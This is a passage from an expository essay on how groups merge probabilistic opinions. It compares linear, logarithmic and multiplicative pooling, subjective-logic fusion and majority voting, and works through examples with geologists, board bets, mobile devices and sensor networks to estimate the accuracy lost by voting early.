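The group has one new test result in every column, so a consistent rule would give the same number across the row. The logarithmic pool does so when everyone sees the test, a property statisticians call external Bayesianity. The multiplicative pool does so when only one agent sees it, and Dietrich and List prove that no other kind of rule does in general. If both agents see the test, multiplying counts it twice. The logarithmic pool undercounts private evidence, giving Nora's result only half its weight.

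The linear pool fails in both cases because its weights are fixed. Piet gave a good test result a higher probability than Nora did, so the result is also evidence that he is the better guide. Updating the merged opinion shifts weight towards him, but merging the updated opinions with the old weights does not.

*Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak, 2014) uses an invented company, Acme, to show that such a mismatch can cost money. Acme's board averages its members' probabilities and accepts any bet with a positive expected return. Half the board gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory 1/3, and the other half swaps these probabilities. Everyone treats the two outcomes as independent. A stockbroker offers a bet that costs 20 thousand dollars and pays 37 thousand if exactly one factory succeeds. Every member puts the chance of that at 5/9, so the expected payout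 is about 20.6 thousand dollars and the board accepts.

A year later the anvils fail, and the first bet now pays only if the balloons succeed. The stockbroker offers another bet, which costs 18 thousand and pays 37 thousand if the balloons fail. The board's average is now 1/2, so it values this bet at 18.5 thousand and accepts again. It has paid 38 thousand for the two bets and will receive 37 thousand whatever happens. If the anvils had succeeded, the stockbroker would have offered the mirror-image bet with the same result. The stockbroker could not have guaranteed a loss for any single member in both cases, because each half of the board would accept the second bet in one case and refuse it in the other.

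The logarithmic pool avoids the trap. It gives each of the four combinations of success and failure a probability of 1/4, so the chance that exactly one factory succeeds is 1/2. The first bet is then worth only 18.5 thousand, and the board refuses it, even though every member puts that chance at 5/9. This is less strange than it sounds, because the members agree for incompatible reasons. Half of them expect the anvils to succeed and the balloons to fail, and the other half expect the reverse.

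Russell and colleagues show that no rule can both agree with updating and make the group's probability of a statement depend only on the members' probabilities of that statement, unless one member's opinion always decides. They also prove that if a rule agrees with updating, changes smoothly with the opinions and treats all outcomes alike, it must be a weighted logarithmic pool. Their argument against the linear pool matters most to groups that make a series of related decisions over time, because a group that decides a single question once can't lose money in this way.

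### Averaging or adding

Whether to average or add depends on where the opinions came from. Dietrich and List contrast two extreme cases. In one, all agents have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it. If they all arrive at 0.9, their agreement adds no information, so the group should also be at 0.9. Averaging the log-odds gives this result. In the other, the agents share some background knowledge but otherwise have separate information. If several climate experts have each moved up to 0.9 from a much lower prior because of their own evidence, the group should be above 0.9, and adding the evidence gives that result.

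If the prior is 0.5 and three experts each assign a probability of 0.9, averaging their probabilities gives the group 0.9, while adding their log-odds gives about 0.999. If the experts all read the same report, adding counts that report three times, but if they did separate studies, averaging ignores most of the evidence.

Another result counts against averaging when each agent's opinion deserves trust on its own. Suppose someone would adopt Nora's probability on hearing only hers, Piet's on hearing only his, and the midpoint on hearing both. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera proved in 1995 that this plan is coherent only for someone who is certain that Nora and Piet will never differ. Let Q and R be their probabilities, not yet known. On hearing Q alone, the listener's belief must equal the expected value of the midpoint, which is (Q + the expected value of R)/2. It must also equal Q, so the expected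 value of R given Q is Q. Likewise, the expected value of Q given R is R. It follows that Q², R² and QR all have the same expected value, so the expected value of (Q − R)² is zero, and Q and R are certain to be equal. Pettigrew and Weisberg report that a later proof extends the result, for a finite set of possibilities, to every rule whose answer always lies strictly between two differing opinions. The result does not cover multiplicative pooling, because its answer can lie outside that range.

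A rule can also work in cases other than the two extremes. Suppose someone rolls a die, and one agent learns that the number is even while another learns that it is above three. The first gives 1/3 each to two, four and six, and the second gives 1/3 each to four, five and six. Although each agent's information was private, the logarithmic pool over the six faces gives 1/2 each to four and six, which is what an agent with both pieces of information would believe. The linear pool gives 1/6 each to two and five, even though one agent has ruled out each of them. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart identify conditions, which they call restrictive, under which the logarithmic pool agrees with full Bayesian reasoning in this way. One condition is that the agents share a prior.

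Full Bayesian reasoning treats the reported opinions as data. An observer asks how probable this exact set of reports would be if there were oil and if there were none, then updates the probability of oil. In principle, the method handles every kind of overlap. Dietrich and List doubt that it is practical, because it requires a probability for every possible set of reports and it is unclear where a group would get these probabilities.

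### Extremising

Most real groups have partly shared and partly separate information. Extremising is a compromise for such cases. The group averages the agents' movements away from the prior and multiplies the average by a factor d:

group log-odds = L₀ + d × average of (Lᵢ − L₀)

Multiplying the agents' average log-odds by a factor d gives the logarithmic pool with equal weights when d = 1, and multiplicative pooling when d is the number of agents. Values in between suit agents who share some of their evidence. Suppose two agents start at 0.5. Both read a report that doubles the odds, and each then makes a private discovery that doubles them again. Both end at odds of 4 to 1, or 0.8. Together they have one report and two discoveries, which give odds of 8 to 1, or 0.89. The right value of d is therefore 1.5, since 4^1.5 = 8.

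The right extremising factor can't be worked out from the probabilities alone, because two agents who both report 0.8 may share all of their evidence or none of it. A group has to estimate the factor from past cases or from knowledge of which agents have seen which evidence. Overconfident agents need a smaller factor, because extremising multiplies their excess confidence along with their evidence.

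Extremising also has to start from the right prior. Pushing the average away from 0.5 assumes a prior of 0.5. Suppose three agents have each moved from a prior of 0.1 to 0.3 on separate evidence. With d = 3, pushing away from 0.5 lowers the group's probability to 0.07, while pushing away from 0.1 raises it to 0.86, which is correct.

### Fusing opinions that include their uncertainty

All these rules treat Nora's 0.4 in the same way however much she knows. Subjective logic keeps the amount of evidence as a separate number, and its fusion rules use it. Suppose the geologists judge the field by similar fields elsewhere. Nora knows of three, one of which had oil. Piet knows of eight, seven of which had oil. With a base rate of 0.5, the urn formula gives these opinions:

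| | Belief b | Disbelief d | Uncertainty u | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora (1 for, 2 against) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Piet (7 for, 1 against) | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Averaging fusion (4 for, 1.5 against) | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Cumulative fusion (8 for, 3 against) | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

Cumulative fusion adds the observations. It suits independent sources, such as observers who watched the same process at different times. Averaging fusion takes the mean of the observations and suits dependent sources, such as observers who watched at the same time. The formulas work directly on the opinions. For averaging fusion,

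b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁)/(u₁ + u₂) and u = 2u₁u₂/(u₁ + u₂)

and for cumulative fusion,

b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁)/(u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂) and u = u₁u₂/(u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

Disbelief follows the same formula as belief. *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl, 2018) converts belief back to the number of observations in favour with r = 2b/u, and the number against is 2d/u.

Fusion multiplies each agent's belief by the other agent's uncertainty, so the less uncertain agent gets more weight. When the agents share a base rate, averaging fusion is a linear pool of their projected probabilities with weights proportional to 1/u. Piet has half Nora's uncertainty, so he gets twice her weight, and the fused probability is (0.4 + 2 × 0.8)/3 = 0.67. If Nora's 0.4 came from 98 fields, 39 of them with oil, her uncertainty would be 0.02 and her weight ten times Piet's. Either kind of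 fusion would then give about 0.44.

Cumulative fusion gives 0.69 for Nora and Piet, while multiplicative pooling gave 0.73. Both rules assume independent evidence, but they suit different kinds of it. Multiplicative pooling suits evidence about this particular field, such as a seismic survey, and enough such evidence could settle whether the field has oil. Cumulative fusion suits evidence from similar fields, which only shows how often fields of this type have oil. If 80 per cent of them do, looking at a thousand more would still leave the probability near 0.8. If two geologists each know of a separate set of eight similar fields, seven of them with oil, cumulative fusion gives 0.83, while multiplicative pooling would give 0.94.

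The two approaches agree if the agents pool their opinions about the share itself. Pettigrew and Weisberg give an example with a coin of unknown bias. Two friends start out treating all biases as equally likely, and each tosses the coin 20 times in private. One gets 5 heads and the other 15. Each then has a curve showing how plausible each possible bias is. The linear pool of the curves has two humps, one for each friend. Multiplying the curves gives exactly the curve for 20 heads in 40 tosses, with a single peak at one half. Multiplying such curves adds the counts, as cumulative fusion does, and taking their geometric mean averages the counts, as averaging fusion does.

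In averaging fusion, an agent who knows nothing still dilutes the others' evidence. For example, merging Piet's opinion with an empty one lowers it from 0.8 to 0.75. Cumulative fusion leaves Piet's opinion unchanged. So does weighted belief fusion, which weights each agent's evidence by their confidence when averaging and so gives an empty opinion no weight.

Averaging opinions two at a time also doesn't work, because the last agent to join would get half the weight. Van der Heijden and colleagues give formulas that merge all the opinions at once. They also correct an earlier formula for groups in which some agents have zero uncertainty. Zero uncertainty corresponds to infinite evidence, so the corrected rule discards the opinions of agents with any uncertainty. If software records an agent's plain probability of 0.6 as b = 0.6, d = 0.4 and u = 0, that agent will accidentally overrule a colleague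 with a thousand observations.

### Merging the evidence instead of the probabilities

Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, argue that groups should merge their evidence before working out a probability. In their example, Ahmed has seen 100 tosses of a coin with 30 heads, and Beatrice has seen 10 tosses with 3 heads. Both put the chance of heads on the next toss at 0.3, so their average is also 0.3. But a group belief of 0.3 could come from 3 heads in 10 tosses, 30 in 100 or 33 in 110. If the next ten tosses are all heads, a group that starts from 3 in 10 moves to 0.65, while one that starts from 33 in 110 moves only to 0.36.

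Subjective logic also records how much evidence there is, but not which evidence it is. If Beatrice's ten tosses were among those that Ahmed saw, the group has seen 100 tosses, not 110, so Babic and colleagues subtract the overlap. Suppose Nora's and Piet's lists also overlap, with one dry field on both. Together they know of eight fields with oil and two without, which gives 0.75. Cumulative fusion counts the shared dry field twice and gives 0.69, and averaging fusion gives 0.67.

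This method works only if agents can show each other their evidence and identify which of it they have in common. Two doctors can do this if both have examined the same patient and one has also run a molecular test. A forecaster who receives two analysts' numbers without their reasons can't tell what evidence the analysts have in common. Babic and colleagues suggest that the forecaster use the method as a benchmark, by asking which combined numbers would be reasonable given what the analysts might have seen.

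### One threshold, applied to the merged opinion

After merging, the group compares its one probability with one threshold, F/(F + M), where F is the group's loss from a wrong yes and M is its loss from a wrong no. Whether members are sceptical or credulous in their own decisions doesn't matter, as long as they report their beliefs accurately. With a subjective-logic opinion, the threshold applies to the projected probability, which depends partly on the base rate, so a group with no evidence, a base rate of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4 will answer yes. If that seems unacceptable, the group can set a separate limit on uncertainty and give no answer above it.

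Raumer and colleagues use this procedure for their mobile devices. One device in each group collects the members' opinions and merges them by averaging fusion, and a single decision function then turns the result into a yes or no. They prefer this to discretising early because it takes the confidence of each opinion into account.

The group's decision can depend on which merging rule it uses. Suppose a dry well would cost the geologists' company 5 million dollars and a missed oil field would cost it 3 million. The threshold is then 0.625. If a dry well would cost 7 million instead, the threshold rises to 0.7.

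| Merging rule | Group probability | Drill at threshold 0.625? | Drill at threshold 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.60 | No | No |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.62 | No | No |
| Averaging fusion | 0.67 | Yes | No |
| Cumulative fusion | 0.69 | Yes | No |
| Multiplicative pool, prior 0.5 | 0.73 | Yes | Yes |
| Multiplicative pool, prior 0.2 | 0.91 | Yes | Yes |

At a threshold of 0.5 all six rules give yes, so the choice of rule matters only when the threshold lies between their results. Those results can differ much more when one agent is nearly certain and the others lean slightly the other way. A single rule can also give both answers, depending on which possibilities the group merges its opinions on. Acme's first bet is worth taking if the chance that exactly one factory succeeds is above 20/37, or about 0.54. If the board merges its opinions on all four combinations of success and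 failure, the logarithmic pool gives 1/2, so the answer is no. If the board merges only its opinions on whether exactly one factory will succeed, the same rule gives 5/9, so the answer is yes. Russell and colleagues point out that merging on the coarser question discards the information that the later bets depend on. A group that uses the logarithmic pool should therefore settle on the list of possibilities before it looks at the threshold.

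## A confident minority against a weakly opposed majority

All six merging rules gave the geologists the same answer at a threshold of 0.5. In a larger group, counting votes and merging opinions can give different answers even at that threshold, especially when one agent is nearly sure and several others lean slightly the other way. Raumer and colleagues used this case to argue that a group should merge its members' opinions before converting them to a yes or no.

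The software sorts the people at a gathering into conversations. Each opinion concerns a pair of people and depends on the distance between them and the angle of their shoulders. When somebody walks up to a group of three, the newcomer's device holds one opinion for each member. Suppose these are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. If the device has to vote, it needs a rule for turning the three opinions into one answer. Under a sceptical rule, it votes yes only if every pair passes the threshold, so it votes no here. Under a gullible rule, it votes yes even though one pair fails. If the opinions are equally uncertain, merging them first gives 0.73, and only that number has to pass a threshold.

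Raumer and colleagues compare two groups of five agents. In the first, one agent has a slight disbelief and four have a strong belief, and the researchers find it reasonable to ignore the one. In the second, one agent has a strong belief and four have a slight disbelief, and the researchers consider overruling the one a worse choice. A majority vote overrules the single agent in both cases. Raumer and colleagues conclude that discretising beliefs loses information and should happen as late as possible.

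Raumer and colleagues argue for late discretising, but they never tested it against a voting version on the same opinions. They compared their protocol, which merges first, with a central program that used the same opinions and saw the whole room. On a recording of nine people, the protocol scored 0.80 on the Rand index, which measures how well two groupings match, and the central program scored 0.77, with a spread of about 0.2 around both scores. The result suggests that the devices can manage without a central view.

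### One profile under every rule

Suppose one agent assigns a probability of 0.95 to yes and four assign 0.45, with a threshold of 0.5. Thresholding each agent first gives a vote of one to four, so the group decision is no. Combining the beliefs first with a linear pool gives (0.95 + 4 × 0.45)/5 = 0.55, so the decision is yes.

The log-odds rules give yes by a wider margin. The confident agent has odds of 19 to 1, and the other four each have odds of 9 to 11. If everyone started at 0.5 and found independent evidence, the group's odds are 19 × (9/11)⁴ = 8.5, a probability of 0.89. The logarithmic pool takes the fifth root of the same product, which gives a probability of 0.61. The table also shows the results if those four are at 0.35 instead.

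| Rule | One at 0.95, four at 0.45 | One at 0.95, four at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 to 4: no | 1 to 4: no |
| Linear pool | 0.55: yes | 0.47: no |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.61: yes | 0.52: yes |
| Multiplicative pool, prior 0.5 | 0.89: yes | 0.61: yes |
| Averaging fusion | 0.73: yes | 0.68: yes |

The linear pool switches to no when the four agents' probabilities fall to 0.3875, and the log-odds rules switch at about 0.324. Between those two values, the answer depends on which merging rule the group uses.

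For the fusion row, the confident agent has b = 0.9, d = 0 and u = 0.1, equivalent to 18 observations, all in favour. Each of the four agents at 0.45 has b = 0.2, d = 0.3 and u = 0.5, equivalent to two observations. With weights of 1/u, the confident agent counts for 10 and the others for 2 each, so the fused probability is (10 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.45)/18 = 0.73. In the second column, the four agents have b = 0.1 and d = 0.4 instead.

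The result would be different if the four had reached 0.45 from a lot of evidence. Suppose each has 98 observations, 44 for and 54 against. Each then has an uncertainty of 0.02 and a weight of 50, and the fused probability falls to 0.47, so the group decides no. The decision switches from yes to no when each of the four has about 43 observations. An agent at 0.95, unlike one at 0.45, can't be very uncertain in this formalism. With a base rate of 0.5, its uncertainty is at most 0.1, since a higher value would leave too little belief to reach 0.95.

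Someone who sees only the votes could easily take the four-to-one result for strong evidence. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority is right when the voters are independent and each is right with probability p:

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

Here d is the winning margin. The size of the group doesn't matter, so a four-to-one majority is as likely to be right as a three-to-none majority. If each voter is right 70 per cent of the time, that probability is 0.93. An observer who knows only the count and the voters' record would therefore put the probability of yes at 0.07, while one who sees the opinions and combines them as independent evidence would put it at 0.89. The four no voters are barely better than chance on this question, and their combined opinions give odds of only about 2.2 to 1 against the statement.

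### One formula for all the rules

For a yes-or-no question, all these procedures except fusion have the same form. The group turns each opinion p into a score g(p), adds the scores and answers yes if the total exceeds a bound B:

g(p₁) + g(p₂) + … + g(pₙ) > B

Let t be the threshold, L(p) the log-odds of p, and L₀ the log-odds of the prior. The rules then differ only in the score and the bound.

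| Rule | Score g(p) | Bound B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if p > t, otherwise 0 | n/2 |
| Linear pool | p | n·t |
| Logarithmic pool | L(p) | n·L(t) |
| Multiplicative pool | L(p) | L(t) + (n − 1)·L₀ |

The bounds follow from the earlier definitions. For example, the linear pool exceeds t when the sum of the probabilities exceeds n·t. If agents have different weights, the group multiplies each score by the agent's weight. Averaging fusion is a weighted rule when all agents share a base rate, and the group then answers yes when the sum of (p − t)/u over the agents is above zero. Extremising uses log-odds as the scores, with the bound n·L₀ + n·(L(t) − L₀)/d, where d is the extremising factor.

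The logarithmic and multiplicative pools use the same score, and their bounds coincide when the threshold equals the prior. They then always lead to the same decision, however different their probabilities are, which is why 0.61 and 0.89 both gave yes above. A group with a prior and threshold of 0.5 can therefore choose between these two rules without settling whether its members' evidence overlaps.

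The scores also show how many weak opponents one confident agent can outweigh. With a threshold of 0.5, each opinion pushes the total up or down from the balance point. Under the linear pool, an agent at 0.95 pushes it up by 0.45 and an agent at 0.45 pushes it down by 0.05, a ratio of nine to one. In log-odds the pushes are 2.94 and 0.20, a ratio of nearly fifteen to one. In a vote they are equal. So a single agent at 0.95 beats up to eight agents at 0.45 under the linear pool and up to 14 under the log-odds rules. An agent at 0.999 beats up to nine under the linear pool and up to 34 under the log-odds rules.

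### When a minority can win

Under the linear pool, no agent can add more than 1 to the sum. In a group of five with a threshold of 0.5, the sum has to exceed 2.5, so the other four must contribute more than 1.5 even if the fifth is certain. If their average is below 0.375, a single agent can't win. More generally, if a share f of the group is certain of yes, the rest must average more than

(t − f)/(1 − f)

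for the group to answer yes. A certain minority of 30 per cent needs the other members to average more than 0.29. One certain agent in a group of 101 needs them to average more than 0.495, so in a large group it can only tip a nearly balanced question.

Log-odds are unbounded, so one agent can outweigh any number of others if its probability is close enough to 0 or 1. Against four agents at 0.2, each with odds of 4 to 1 against the statement, it needs odds above 4⁴ = 256 to 1, a probability of about 0.996. Against a hundred agents at 0.45, it needs odds of about 520 million to 1. Few people have evidence that strong, but anyone can report such a probability. Changing a report from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 2.3 to the agent's log-odds, enough to cancel eleven more agents at 0.45. The log-odds rules therefore depend heavily on small differences near certainty, which people and programs may judge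 poorly.

A group can limit a confident agent's influence by capping the score. If it treats every opinion above 0.9 as 0.9 and every opinion below 0.1 as 0.1, the agent at 0.95 contributes 2.20 instead of 2.94. That agent still wins against four agents at 0.45 but loses to four at 0.35. Raumer and colleagues propose a similar limit for fusion, a minimum level of uncertainty, so that malicious agents can't increase their weight. Suppose four agents are at 0.05 with u = 0.1, and a fifth claims b = 0.999 with u = 0.001. Averaging fusion gives 0.96, so the fifth agent decides the outcome. If the group raises the fifth agent's uncertainty to 0.1 and lowers its belief to 0.9, the fused probability is 0.23.

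The threshold also affects which minority has the advantage. At a threshold of 0.9, the linear pool makes it hard for a confident agent to win a yes and easy for a doubter to prevent one. A certain agent needs the other four to average more than 0.875. If four agents are at 0.95 and the fifth is at 0.6, the average is 0.88 and the answer is no, even though the fifth agent also thinks the statement is probably true. A majority vote gives yes by four to one, and so does the logarithmic pool, at 0.92. So merging beliefs first, as Raumer and colleagues prefer, can favour a fairly unsure minority over a confident majority if the group uses plain averages and a high threshold.

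With a low quota, thresholding each agent first can let even a barely convinced minority win. If the quota is one, a single agent at 0.51 beats four at 0.01.

### When every member would answer no

The two orders can disagree even without a minority. Suppose five agents are all at 0.8 and the threshold is 0.9. All five vote no, so no quota can produce a yes. The linear and logarithmic pools both give 0.8, so the decision is still no. But if the agents started at 0.5 and each found independent evidence, their odds multiply to 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1, a probability of about 0.999. Two such agents would be enough, since odds of 16 to 1 are a probability of 0.94.

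Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call this effect synergy. They borrow an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor works out a drug dose and is 0.97 confident in it, after allowing for a possible slip. An equally qualified colleague independently reaches the same dose with 0.96 confidence. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence to 0.965, which would be odd given that the colleague agreed. Multiplying the odds instead raises it to about 0.999. Similarly, two spectators who are each 0.8 confident that a certain horse won should both become more confident when they learn that they agree.

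The argument treats a colleague's opinion as a measurement. Suppose the colleague rounds to the nearest tenth and tends to report high numbers when the statement is true and low ones when it is false. In the simplest version that Easwaran et al. consider, a report of 0.8 has a probability of 8/55 if the statement is true and 2/55 if it is false. Hearing it therefore multiplies the listener's odds by four, which is the colleague's own odds. Easwaran et al. offer multiplying by the colleague's odds as a rule of thumb for people who can't do the full Bayesian calculation. They also argue, under much weaker assumptions, that any report more probable if the statement is true than if it is false should raise the listener's confidence, whatever the listener believed before.

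The five agents at 0.8 could pass a threshold of 0.9 even if they share much of their information. That threshold requires odds of 9 to 1, and the first agent supplies 4 to 1. The other four reports must together multiply the odds by 2.25, or about 1.22 each, whereas independent reports would each multiply them by 4.

If the evidence is independent, the group passes the threshold for any prior below about 0.77. A high prior can overturn a unanimous yes. If five agents start at 0.9 and separate evidence lowers each to 0.6, they all vote yes at a threshold of 0.5, but their combined evidence lowers the group's belief to about 0.001.

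### Should the confident minority prevail?

The answer depends on whether the group puts accuracy or fairness first. Dietrich and List point out that the opinions of more competent members should count for more if the goal is accuracy, while fairness may require giving everyone the same weight.

For the mobile devices, only the evidence seems to matter, since overruling a phone is not unfair to it. One phone may lie on a table between two people who are talking, while four others are in pockets and have poor data. The four weak opinions then mostly reflect a lack of information. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) makes the related point that a layperson can sometimes settle a disagreement between experts by multiplying their odds, which in effect adds up their evidence.

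This case for the minority assumes that the confident agent's number is well calibrated, which a group can't take for granted, and that the agent knows something the others don't. If all five agents have examined the same material, one has judged it to support 0.95 and four have judged it to support 0.45. The group might then reasonably suspect the outlier of a mistake and use the median opinion, which is 0.45. For an odd number of agents with a common threshold, the median passes the threshold exactly when a majority of the agents do. A majority vote therefore gives the same decision as merging by the median, and is just as resistant to extreme reports. So even a group that cares only about accuracy can have a reason to count votes.

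Groups can't always tell which situation they are in. Easwaran and colleagues discuss two people who sort male from female chicks by sight without being able to explain how. Looking at the same chick, one is 0.7 confident that it is male and the other is 0.9 confident. They may be responding to different features of it. If they are, multiplying their odds gives a combined confidence of 0.95. If they are responding to the same features, an average of about 0.8 is more sensible. With a threshold of 0.9, the group would call the chick male in the first case but not in the second, and neither person knows which case applies.

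The fairness argument for counting votes is that everyone should have an equal say. Kenneth May's 1952 theorem supports it. When each voter reports only which of two options they favour, majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one changed vote break a tie. But the theorem is about votes. When agents report graded opinions, any rule that gives every agent the same score function also treats them alike, including the linear and logarithmic pools. Those who want votes to count equally therefore need a stronger principle, that a member should not gain influence by holding a stronger opinion.

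That principle is easier to defend when members are deciding how to live together than on a court, where the judges are supposed to find the right answer. *Five to Four* (2014), an essay on narrow court rulings, questions whether the usual defences of majority decision in a democracy also apply to judges. Those defences are that it is efficient, finds the best answer, and respects political equality.

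Political theorists have argued about a similar problem since the 1950s. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Robert Dahl asked whether a bare majority with a slight preference should defeat a large minority with a strong one. He thought that even people who normally accept majority rule might find such a result intolerable. According to *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez, 2019), he saw no realistic remedy, partly because nobody can observe how strongly other people feel. *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory* (Kendall and Carey, 1968) describes two couples choosing what to do after dinner. Three of the four don't much care, but the fourth is exhausted and wants only to sit and talk. Some theorists find it obvious that he should have his way. Kendall and Carey reject the idea that a strong preference should win just because it is strong. They worry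 more that a political system may become unstable if it fails to secure its members' cooperation.

A similar calculation arises in voting. In an example from *Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015), 10,000 people would each gain 100 dollars' worth of benefit from a park, and 11,000 would each lose 2 dollars' worth. A majority vote rejects the park, although building it would bring a net gain of 978,000 dollars. The vote counts each person as plus or minus one, while the net gain depends on how much each person gains or loses.

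Posner and Weyl note that ancient assemblies that voted by shouting allowed for strength of feeling. In Sparta, men shut in a nearby house judged which cry was louder, so a passionate minority could beat a half-hearted majority. Posner and Weyl propose quadratic voting, in which people buy votes and the total price is the square of the number bought. The price of each additional vote rises roughly in proportion to the number already bought, so someone with fifty times the stake will buy about fifty times as many votes. Under this system, the supporters in the park example would win easily.

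Casella and Sanchez tested simplified versions of quadratic voting and of a scheme called storable votes, in which each voter gets one bonus vote to use on any of several questions. They asked 647 Californians about four propositions in 2016. Neither scheme changed the majority's decision on any of them. They then drew 10,000 simulated electorates from the pooled answers. A minority won at least once in 34 per cent of these under quadratic voting and in 18 per cent under storable votes. On average, both schemes left voters slightly better off than majority voting, judged by the voters' own ratings of importance, but the differences were not statistically significant. Voters were worse off overall in about one in seven of the simulations in which a minority won. The respondents also put all their weight on a single question more often than is optimal in theory.

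Such evidence doesn't transfer directly to graded opinions, because wanting something strongly differs from being sure of it. *Intense Preferences, Strong Beliefs and Democratic Decision-Making* (1988) asks whether intensity should count at all when people are making judgements, and examines the objection that pressure groups, vote trading and point voting fail to separate strong wants from strong beliefs. For example, someone who is 0.95 confident that a dam is unsafe but lives far away, and a neighbour who is only 0.45 confident but could lose their house, might both argue forcefully at a meeting.

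A group can separate beliefs from stakes by asking its members for both. It merges the beliefs into one probability and uses the stakes to set the threshold. If it is willing to add up losses across people, as Posner and Weyl do, the threshold is still F/(F + M), where F and M are now the members' total losses from a false yes and a false no. Suppose the group must decide whether a dam is unsafe. The neighbour would lose 100 if the group wrongly answered no, and four other members would each lose 10 in extra taxes if it wrongly answered yes. The threshold is 40/140, or about 0.29, so the group should answer yes even if its merged belief is only 0.45. The neighbour's large stake lowers the threshold, so the neighbour doesn't need to overstate the danger.

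## How much accuracy is lost by discretising early

When one agent assigns a probability of 0.95 and four assign 0.45, a vote can override good evidence. How often this produces a wrong answer depends on how evidence varies between agents and between cases, so estimating the lost accuracy requires a model of the evidence.

### The loss among equally good agents

The standard model is the one behind the earlier table of credulous and sceptical agents, except that each agent now draws its signal from a bell curve centred on +m if the statement is true and on −m if it is false. The standard deviation is still 1 and the prior is still 0.5. The two errors are equally bad, and the signals are independent given the truth. A signal x gives an agent log-odds of 2mx, so an agent with a positive signal thinks the statement more likely true than false.

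A group that combines first adds the log-odds, which here amounts to adding the signals. If the statement is true, the sum of n signals averages nm and has a standard deviation of √n. The group is therefore right with probability Φ(m√n), where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. Under threshold-first, each agent votes by the sign of its signal and is right with probability Φ(m), and the majority decides. With m = 0.5, the results are:

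| Agents | Right when the group adds signals | Right when the group counts votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| 3 | 80.7% | 77.3% |
| 9 | 93.3% | 89.0% |
| 15 | 97.4% | 94.2% |
| 25 | 99.4% | 97.8% |

For odd-sized groups, voting is at most about 4.5 percentage points less accurate than adding signals. But the ratio of their error rates keeps growing with group size, and a group of 25 that votes makes more than three times as many mistakes as one that adds signals. Nine agents who report their signals do about as well as 14 who vote.

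When m is small, the ratio follows from the height of the bell curve at its centre, which is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Moving the curve by m raises the chance of a yes vote from 0.5 to about 0.5 + 0.40m. A single vote has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the truth of the statement moves a vote by 0.40m/0.5 = 0.80m standard deviations, compared with m for the signal itself. Combining n agents multiplies either shift by √n, so the number of agents needed for a given accuracy is inversely proportional to the square of the shift. That square is m² for a signal and (2/π)m², or about 0.64m², for a vote. Votes therefore carry about 64 per cent of the information, and a voting group needs π/2, or about 1.57, times as many agents to be equally accurate. *A General Framework for Transmission with Transceiver Distortion and Some Applications* (2010) shows the same loss in radio, where the effective signal-to-noise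 ratio drops to 2/π of the original when a receiver keeps only the sign of a weak signal.

In a large group of n agents, the probability of error shrinks roughly like e^(−cn), and *Distributed Detection in Ad Hoc Networks Through Quantized Consensus* (2016) notes that c is typically smaller with one-bit reports than with full ones. In the bell-curve model with signal strength m, c is m²/2 when signals are added and −ln(2√(p(1 − p))) when agents vote, where p is the chance that one vote is right. At m = 0.5 these are 0.125 and 0.079, so c for voting is 63 per cent of c for added signals. This ratio falls slowly as signals get stronger. It is 60 per cent at m = 2, where a lone agent is right 98 per cent of the time, and approaches 50 per cent for still stronger signals.

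The 64 per cent figure also applies only when agents split their signals at the midpoint. *Performance Analysis for Channel Estimation with 1-bit ADC and Unknown Quantization Threshold* (2017) gives a formula for the share of information kept at other thresholds when signals are weak. A threshold one standard deviation off centre keeps 44 per cent, and a threshold two standard deviations off keeps 13 per cent.

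### Allowing a third or fourth answer

A group doesn't have to choose between bare votes and exact probabilities. For weak signals, the same kind of calculation gives the share of information that a few possible answers keep, if the agents use the best cut-offs and the group uses the best weights:

| Answers allowed | Information kept | Agents needed, relative to full reports |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, no | 64% | 1.57 |
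| Yes, don't know, no | 81% | 1.23 |
| Definitely yes, probably yes, probably no, definitely no | 88% | 1.13 |

With three possible answers, agents should say "don't know" when their signal is within 0.61 standard deviations of the midpoint, which happens in 46 per cent of cases. With four, the line between "probably" and "definitely" lies 0.98 standard deviations from the midpoint, and one "definitely" should count as much as 3.3 "probablys". So most of the loss disappears if agents can mark their weak opinions as weak. Chamberland and Veeravalli (2007) observe in *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications* that, for a wide range of detection problems, the first few bits contain nearly all the information that matters.

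They also prove that if a network can transmit only a fixed number of bits in total, and a one-bit report carries more than half the information of a full observation, then the best large network consists of many sensors that send one bit each. In the weak-signal case, a second bit from the same sensor can raise its contribution from 64% of a full observation's information to at most 100%, while the same bit from a new sensor adds another 64%. This result favours votes when communication is the scarce resource. A hospital that asks three doctors for a diagnosis is in the opposite position, since another doctor is expensive and each doctor can give a probability as easily as a yes.

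### When voting loses nothing, and when it loses a lot

Voting loses no accuracy if each agent's vote reveals its whole opinion. Suppose each agent has run the same kind of test, which is right 70 per cent of the time whether the statement is true or false. With even prior odds, every agent gives the statement a probability of either 0.7 or 0.3, so its log-odds are 0.85 or −0.85. The sum of the log-odds is then 0.85 times the lead of yes votes over no votes, so anyone who sees the count can work out the merged opinion exactly. If a false yes is nine times as bad as a false no, the sum must exceed 2.20, which takes a lead of three votes. The agents must still vote by a threshold between 0.3 and 0.7. If each applied the group's threshold of 0.9 to its own opinion, all of them would always vote no and the count would carry no information.

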